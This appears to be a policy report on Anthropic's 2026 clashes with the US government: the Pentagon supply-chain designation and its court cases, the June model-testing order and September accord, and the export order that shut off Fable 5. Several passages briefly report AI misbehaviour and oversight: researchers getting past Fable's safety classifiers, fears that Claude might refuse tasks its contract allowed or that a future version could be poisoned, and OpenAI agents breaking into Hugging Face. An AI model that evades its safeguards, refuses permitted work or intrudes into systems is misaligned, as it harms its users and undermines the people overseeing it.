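Congress passed Section 3252 of Title 10 in 2010 to protect military computer systems from tampering. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. To use it, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the four-page assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

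Section 4713 of Title 41, a 2018 law, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. An agency normally has to notify a company and let it respond before excluding it, but in an urgent case the agency can act first. A company that objects goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

A designation bars a contractor from supplying the company's products for the Pentagon systems it covers, or relying on them in that work. The contractor can still use Claude for its other customers and its own business. Hegseth's post claimed a far broader ban. Anthropic replied at once that he had no statutory authority for it, and the government's lawyers eventually conceded this in court. The Pentagon still applied the designation broadly. On March 5 its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all of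 the department's systems.

Michael was still negotiating on March 4, two days after he described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. He emailed Amodei new contract language that day and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both suits on March 9. In California it challenged the two posts and the section 3252 designation before Judge Lin, who blocked all three on March 26 while the case went ahead. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

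Lin also found that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because she read it as covering covert sabotage and Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers shifted to arguing that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

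The section 4713 case went worse for Anthropic. On April 8, during the war with Iran, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed military needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

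On September 25 the judges upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but he thought the statute depended on what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

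| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Both posts and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked | April 8: left in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Days from suit to main ruling | 171 | 200 |
| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing pending in late November |

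The results differ partly because the statutes do. One uses "adversary" and "subvert", which suggest hostile intent, while the other uses "any person" and "manipulate", which can cover a company that means well. The judges also emphasized different facts. Lin stressed that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them, while Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions can be accurate, because training may lead a model to refuse a request even if nobody at the company is watching.

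Katsas's reading could apply widely, since many software companies build limits into their products and argue with customers about them. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests.

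### What the lawsuits achieved

Anthropic's lawsuit worked faster than anything else the company tried. The first court order came 17 days after it sued and lifted the ban on Claude across the civilian government. Amodei had negotiated directly with an under secretary for three months and had met the defense secretary in person, which is more access than most lobbyists can get, but the Pentagon still acted against his company.

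The March order gave only partial relief. The law firm A&O Shearman warned contractors afterward that they still had duties under section 4713. Since September, a court has allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude and to keep contractors from using it in defense work.

The lawsuits also could not give Anthropic the contract terms it wanted, though they protected it from some of the punishment for refusing the Pentagon's. No judge ordered the Pentagon to accept limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Hegseth's memorandum still required officials to demand "any lawful use" from every supplier.

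Legal fees were probably a small part of what the dispute cost Anthropic. Judge Lin records that more than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and that one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might have had to give in before any judge ruled.

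A donor cannot sue over someone else's contract, but anyone with a relevant interest can ask to submit a "friend of the court" brief, which is fairly cheap. In Washington, retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil-liberties groups, technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit still ruled against it. In California, Lin cited similar briefs from trade associations and AI workers as evidence that the government's actions would discourage others from speaking.

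### Anthropic's political position

Anthropic was spending on politics throughout the dispute. On February 12, about two weeks before Trump's post, it announced its $20 million gift to Public First, the group that favors stricter AI rules. It was also lobbying in Washington. There is no sign that the gift or the lobbying helped it with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's political ties may have hurt it. Trump called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Fox News ran a headline about its "Democratic ties" coming under fire. Hegseth mocked its links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. In a leaked memo, Amodei told employees that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and favored AI regulation. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's main super PAC in 2025, and OpenAI got a contract the same day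 Anthropic lost its contract.

But Amodei was not a neutral judge of the government's motives, and OpenAI had accepted the lawful-use clause. Anthropic already publicly supported AI regulation when the Pentagon signed its agreement with the company in July 2025. In his four-page assessment, Michael complained about Anthropic's contract terms and its statements to the press but did not mention donations. He was still trying to make a deal on March 4, which would be odd if the administration had mainly wanted to punish a political opponent.

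The disagreement over terms explains why the contract ended, but not why the government went so much further, since the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without telling others to do the same. Lin attributed the extra punishment to Anthropic's public criticism. The company's reputation as a political opponent may also have made the punishment harsher, but the evidence for that is mostly insults.

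A new model improved Anthropic's standing in Washington more than its political money had. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17, and according to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. The Pentagon was defending the designation in court that month. The improvement did not last, because the government later restricted exports of Anthropic's models.

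### Congress and the defense bill

Congress could have settled both disputed uses by law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former Pentagon official, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. The act would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Slotkin sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, so the fiscal 2027 defense bill was the natural place for these limits.

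Negotiators had not agreed on a final text by early December, so no limit on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance or the use of supply-chain designations had become law through that bill. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents. This would give officials more information without restricting what the military does.

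A narrower change could matter more to contractors. If Congress amended section 4713 to cover only hostile actors, the Pentagon could not easily repeat what it did to Anthropic, whatever the full D.C. Circuit decides.

Congress also made little use of the oversight powers it already had. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that left this out, and according to Judge Lin, Congress did not ask for more. The omission had consequences only because Anthropic sued, and Lin gave it as one of her reasons for ruling the designation unlawful.

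## The June 2026 testing order and the September accord

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the White House was deciding what to do about the company's Mythos model. Officials spent weeks drafting an executive order that would invite developers to let the government test such models before release. President Trump planned to sign it on May 21, 2026, but canceled the ceremony a few hours before and signed a slightly different text on June 2. The first version leaked, so outsiders can compare the two word for word, which is rare for a White House decision.

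### The draft and the signed order

The draft was a compromise among officials who wanted different things. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that the Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead in testing models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while the intelligence agencies wanted to do the testing themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media.

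People outside the government were divided too. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI favored the voluntary system in the draft. Technology companies also pushed to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 14, according to reports cited by Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

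| | Draft of May 21 | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest period of early government access | 90 days | 30 days |
| When the period ends | Planned release to "other trusted partners" | The same |
| Who sets the threshold for testing | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same |
| Commerce Department's role in consultations | Through the head of its standards institute | Through the commerce secretary, then the head of the institute |
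| Mandatory licensing | Not authorized | Not authorized, in the same words |

The licensing sentence was already in the draft published in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, word for word, although CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* presented it, along with the shorter access period, as a feature of the new text. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found only two notable changes: the shorter period and the commerce secretary's role. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the two texts nearly identical.

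Even the cut from 90 days to 30 was smaller than it sounds, because both numbers are maximums in a voluntary program and a developer could have offered two weeks under either text. But officials would probably have treated 90 days as the normal request, which is a long time to hold back a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, and point out that a company in the program releases its models later than one outside it.

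The licensing sentence also protects developers less than it seems to. It says only that the section on frontier models does not authorize a licensing requirement, so officials can still restrict a model under another law. They did so under export law ten days after the signing.

### Who spoke to the president

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited company leaders to a ceremony the next day. It cancelled the event about three hours before the start, when some of them were already on planes. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

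The evidence is strongest for a call from David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March. Several news organizations reported the call, citing officials who had worked on the order and had not expected it. The fullest account is *Silicon override* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report. Three senior officials had briefed Sacks on the draft earlier that week, and he told them he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter access period. Reports differ on whether he called Trump on Wednesday night or Thursday morning.

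The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is weaker. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had called him only after declining to sign it. Meta also said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterward. Both men had reason to play down their influence, but one of the Post's own sources placed their calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement. That source said Trump told his staff after the calls that the order could not go forward. So Musk and Zuckerberg may have reinforced a decision Trump had already made.

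Semafor reported that the industry's campaign worked because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Gizmodo cites a less serious explanation from Politico, that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies, which would have spoiled the photographs. Nearly all of these accounts come from anonymous sources, some of whom had just lost an argument with Sacks.

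Sacks's objections are better documented than the timing of the calls. He told Trump that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice, delay small updates to existing models, help China catch up, and give a future administration a tool to abuse. The officials who drafted the order answered that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not be delayed, and that the order would not bind a future president. Their last answer is legally correct, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a future president could impose mandatory testing faster if the NSA already had the tests and staff.

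Much less is known about what happened between May 21 and June 2. Sacks wrote on X that the 30-day limit was "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. He also wrote that participants in discussions he had joined agreed that the order would cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not new versions of existing ones. Neither text restricts coverage in this way. If the NSA follows this understanding, the restriction could exempt more models from review than any of the changes to the text.

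Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps succeeded in delaying the order but lost the larger fight, because Trump signed practically the same document. Judging by the text alone, Cooksey is right, because the NSA kept control of the tests even though Sacks got a shorter period.

### How the classified benchmark works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the signed order, sets out a procedure with five steps:

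1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director first consults other officials, including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
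3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which could include banks, hospitals and utilities that need to fix their software before attackers can use the model.

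Just Security points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although many press accounts wrongly described it as a review before public release. The partners may keep their privileged access indefinitely, so a cautious developer could keep a model from the public for much longer than 30 days and still comply with the order.

The order does not define "access". It could mean an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the model's weights, which would be far more sensitive. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, tells clients to expect careful negotiation over weights, trade secrets and who receives them. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that intelligence agencies had needed a lot of help from the companies in earlier tests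 but now felt ready to take a model and examine it themselves.

The order doesn't let the government block the release of a model it decides is too dangerous. WilmerHale notes that developers keep control of when they release their models, but it expects parts of the voluntary program to appear later in government contracts and security guidance.

Developers learn the threshold only "as appropriate", so a company may not know while training a model whether officials will want to test it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, contrasts this with export control, where the government has published thresholds for measures such as encryption strength and computer performance while keeping its assessment methods secret. Biden's 2023 order on AI also set a public threshold, for the amount of computation used in a training run. That gave companies a clear rule, but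 De Mooy acknowledges that computation is a poor measure of danger, because later training can make a model much more capable without crossing the threshold. Testing what a model can do is technically better, but the government could still publish which kinds of ability lead to a review without revealing the tests.

The order does not require reports to Congress, so legislators are not guaranteed information about the testing. The intelligence committees can ask for classified briefings, but members cannot discuss the details in public. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the decision to have the NSA run the tests. He also promised to watch for signs that the administration was using the tests to pressure companies into making political changes to their products.

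The order gives developers no way to appeal a finding and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If a case did reach court, a judge could examine classified evidence in private, but a company that joined a voluntary program would struggle to show that the government had forced it to do anything. Competitors and customers would have an even harder time, because they might never learn that a review took place.

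### What has happened since June

Within days of the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. That summer OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. De Mooy writes that the episode left basic rules undefined, including when the government's 30 days begin and what happens when they run out. By early August about 100 organizations had early access to advanced models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

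Agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework, the document that sets out how the voluntary program works. They met the deadline, but the White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official replied that the government did not have to share everything that was unclassified.

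A few companies helped shape the document. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), and Axios reports that industry sent back objections. On August 4 officials presented the final version to invited companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the participants have been relying partly on memory. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release rather than early versions. Fortune (2026) and Axios reported that uninvited companies, including smaller developers, did not learn what was in the document.

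Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the government has no real safety test to hide. It also argues that the program's main value is to warn the government about coming cyber abilities, which the government would want to keep private. This is a good reason to keep test results secret, but a weaker reason to hide the rules on deadlines and on choosing partners, which would tell an attacker very little.

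After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, Axios found that the framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public. In September, the release of Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the company's highest level of cyber risk, added to calls for such a process. That month federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026), and the advocacy group Protect Democracy criticized the lack of detail about how the government tests models.

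An outside group could therefore influence the framework mainly by persuading someone who had been invited. Spending on elections offered no direct way in.

### The accord of September 29

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the company's signatory, but Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* lists its chief executive, Sam Altman.

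The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The accord covers more dangers than the June order, including biological and chemical threats and models that break into computer systems without permission.

| | June 2 order | September 29 accord |
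|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Government agencies, led by the NSA | The companies and evaluators they choose |
| Dangers covered | Cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining unintended access to systems |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | During training and use |
| Who must publish the findings | Nobody | Nobody |
| Penalty for not taking part or breaking a promise | None | None in the accord |

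Under the accord, a company can hire an evaluator it likes and withhold an unfavorable report, even from the government. A company's public promise of audits may still have some legal force, because the FTC might treat skipping them as deceiving consumers. But the FTC would have to choose to bring a case against a company whose leader had just signed an agreement with the president.

No draft of the accord has leaked, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies added or removed. The companies clearly had influence, because they could refuse to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had supported the May draft, signed alongside Musk and Zuckerberg, who had reportedly helped to stop that draft. A text that all of them could accept was unlikely to be strict.

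Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as moving in the opposite direction from the June order, toward what Trump called "self-policing". The order remains in place, so the government can still ask to test a model for cyber risks while the company handles the rest. Neither the order nor the accord gives researchers, customers or members of Congress a right to see what an evaluator found. According to ABP Live, the accord says its measures could eventually become law, which would give Congress a role.

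### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. The name follows his order, signed on the day of the accord, that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group of senior officials. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead of all other countries in AI.

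The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around February 1, 2027, four weeks into the new Congress. Members can hold hearings on the report, but the Force will have done most of its work before they take office.

Unlike the August framework, the Force has a broad list of outside groups to work with, including consumers, public-interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring. This is the clearest opening for people without a frontier model to sell or a personal connection to Trump. A group would mainly need to pay staff who can write a useful submission, which costs far less than a congressional campaign.

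But consultation does not give these groups a vote. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many official advisory groups to hold open meetings, but it exempts those made up entirely of federal officials. Clayton can also treat evidence about dangerous capabilities as classified, so a church or consumer group could be commenting without having seen the Force's evidence, while the companies would know more because they built the models.

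### Gifts to the president's causes

Companies and executives can give unlimited sums to several causes associated with a president. An inaugural committee pays for the ceremonies and must disclose its larger donors. Trump's 2025 committee raised about $239 million. Donations for the White House ballroom go through a nonprofit, and the White House has named donors without saying how much most of them gave. Donors can also give to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC.

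| Donor | Known gifts | Reported position on the May draft |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | More than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans in 2024; $5 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025 | Against it; he denies influencing the decision |
| Meta | $1 million to the inaugural committee; an undisclosed amount for the ballroom | Against it; Meta says Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterward |
| OpenAI's leaders | $1 million from Altman to the inaugural committee; $25 million from Brockman and his wife to MAGA Inc. | For it |
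| Google | $1 million to the inaugural committee; $22 million for the ballroom in a settlement of Trump's lawsuit against YouTube | None known |
| Nvidia | $1 million to the inaugural committee; reportedly $25 million for the ballroom | None known |
| Anthropic | None known | For it |

Political gifts do not easily explain the order's text. OpenAI's president had given far more to MAGA Inc. than Musk had, yet Trump withdrew an order that OpenAI supported, then signed nearly the same order less than two weeks later. Anthropic had made no known gifts to these causes and had a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, but officials still asked it to review the framework, and Trump signed an accord with its chief executive.

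Musk's experience also suggests that money gives a donor limited control. He was the largest known donor in the 2024 election and then held a White House role, but in June 2025 he and Trump quarreled publicly over the president's budget bill. Congress passed the bill, and Trump signed it.

None of this rules out an effect. The inaugural gifts came more than a year before the draft, so they were probably not payments for a particular clause, but they may have helped donors get their calls answered. *Silicon override* also describes Musk, Sacks and the major AI companies as donors who could be central to future Republican fundraising. In June 2024, Sacks hosted a San Francisco fundraiser for Trump that reportedly raised about $12 million. A president who hopes for more money before an election has a reason to keep such donors happy even if nobody mentions money, and disclosure reports cannot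 show that motive.

Records of Trump's calls and the edits made between May 21 and June 2 would help. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public cannot request White House records from this term before January 2034.

### Industry access or worry about China

Industry access seems to explain the order's delay better than worry about China alone. Trump had been concerned about Chinese competition throughout the weeks his staff spent writing the draft, and the White House had still sent out invitations. The most important change that night was the call from Sacks, and no new fact about China is known to have emerged.

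But Trump already agreed with much of what Sacks told him. He had revoked Biden's testing requirements, and a source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". If Trump had been firmly committed to testing, one call from a former adviser probably would not have stopped the order.

Worry about China can also support arguments for or against reviews. Some officials told the Post that, without a review process, China could use the new models to attack the United States. Sacks argued that reviews would let China catch up. Trump could care deeply about China and accept either argument, so access to him mattered partly because it determined which one he heard just before the ceremony.

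Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that policy made this way depends on whoever talked to the president last. The June signing suggests that this person's influence can fade quickly. Officials were still worried about Mythos, Bessent's side still wanted an order, and within 12 days they got most of it back. Industry access probably explains the delay and most of the cut from 90 days to 30, while Trump's own views explain why he was so easy to persuade. The classified threshold was already in the draft, so nothing in the two texts suggests that lobbying produced it.

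It is harder to tell whether lobbying shaped the accord, because companies that want to avoid regulation and a president who dislikes it would probably have written much the same text without lobbying.

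## The export order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let foreigners use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that did not authorize any licensing of AI models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the requirement on June 30. Officials acted under a 2018 law and settled the matter with the company by letter, by phone and in meetings, without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

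### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing security flaws. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

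That week, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

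Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

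### The concern and the reply

Officials believed that the bypass could give any Fable user the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its vetted partners. Anthropic replied that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws. When it later tested other models on the same material, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

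Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

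The public's dependence on Anthropic's safeguards gave the government a better argument than the flaws themselves. Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without safeguards, and researchers had got past some of them within days. Anthropic also admitted that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such attacks. Still, a narrow bypass does not prove that a broad one exists, and nobody had found a broad one for Fable by the end of June.

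### Who influenced the decision

Jassy's call started the crisis, but the security agencies were already worried. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that would receive Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists fear of unauthorized Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. So Jassy's call may have given officials an occasion to do what some of them already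 wanted.

Amazon's motives are unclear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the company suffered. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's, and it is unclear whether he expected an export order. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but Axios does not name them. Officials took Jassy seriously because his staff had tested the model and Amazon runs cloud services for much of the government and industry, and those reasons are enough to explain their response to him without any donation.

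Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again after the dispute with the Pentagon. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, so officials' worries extended beyond Anthropic. But that request came before OpenAI's launch, while Anthropic had already launched when it got a 90-minute deadline. Bad relations may have made officials less patient. One person familiar with the government's thinking complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

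### How using a model became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the kind of private notice that the Commerce Department had often sent to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's scope unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The legal reasoning had three steps:

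1. A model is "technology" that export law can control.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.
3. Letting someone use a model over the internet releases the technology.

The second step is well established. Under the rule, a foreigner is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and this included Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The rule also made it almost impossible for Anthropic to cut off only foreigners. Blocking internet addresses abroad would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston counted as foreign too, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also reach Claude through other companies' software. The National Law Review warned businesses that their internal tools and automated agents might be sending foreign employees'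 requests to the restricted models without anyone noticing.

The third step is the weakest. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by trade lawyers at the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or its code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but exempts object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

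Commerce could answer that a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But distillation is laborious, as is reconstructing source code from object code, so the comparison still supports the critics. The order was easier to justify for engineers who handle the weights directly.

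Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities give that worry a factual basis, but notes that the department had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

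Lawyers at the National Law Review called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model for national-security reasons. The Biden administration had written a general rule on model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the new letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. If he is right, Anthropic shut off far more than the law required. But the company had a few hours to decide and faced possible criminal penalties, so it had little reason to test that reading.

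### The engineers in Washington

Anthropic's executives argued with officials by phone on June 12 but failed to persuade them. Amodei kept calling through the weekend, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 14 | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington to meet White House officials |
| June 16 | The first talks end without agreement; Bloomberg publishes Lutnick's letter |
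| June 17 | Amodei and Trump attend the same session at the G7 summit in France |
| June 18 | Politico reports that the two sides are working on a deal |
| June 23 | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce allows selected US organizations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the licence requirement for both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

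Unlike a lobbyist, the engineers could run Amazon's technique on other models, explain why the classifiers had let those requests through, and build a new safeguard. Over the next two weeks they trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and researchers from CAISI, the government's testing center, examined it. Anthropic reports that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's testers thought more highly of the original safeguards than the officials who ordered the shutdown did.

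The best evidence that the technical work mattered is that officials softened their demands. Early in the talks they reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which most specialists consider impossible. They eventually accepted a fix for one bypass technique, along with some promises. The engineers may have persuaded them that the first demand made no sense, or the new classifier may have given them a respectable way to back down. The timing fits both explanations.

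In 1945 the atomic scientists taught physics to legislators and reporters. Anthropic's engineers, who worked for the company with the most to lose, made their case privately to a few officials. Independent experts could sign a letter, but most had not seen Amazon's report, and they could not test the claims about Fable while it was offline.

### The terms

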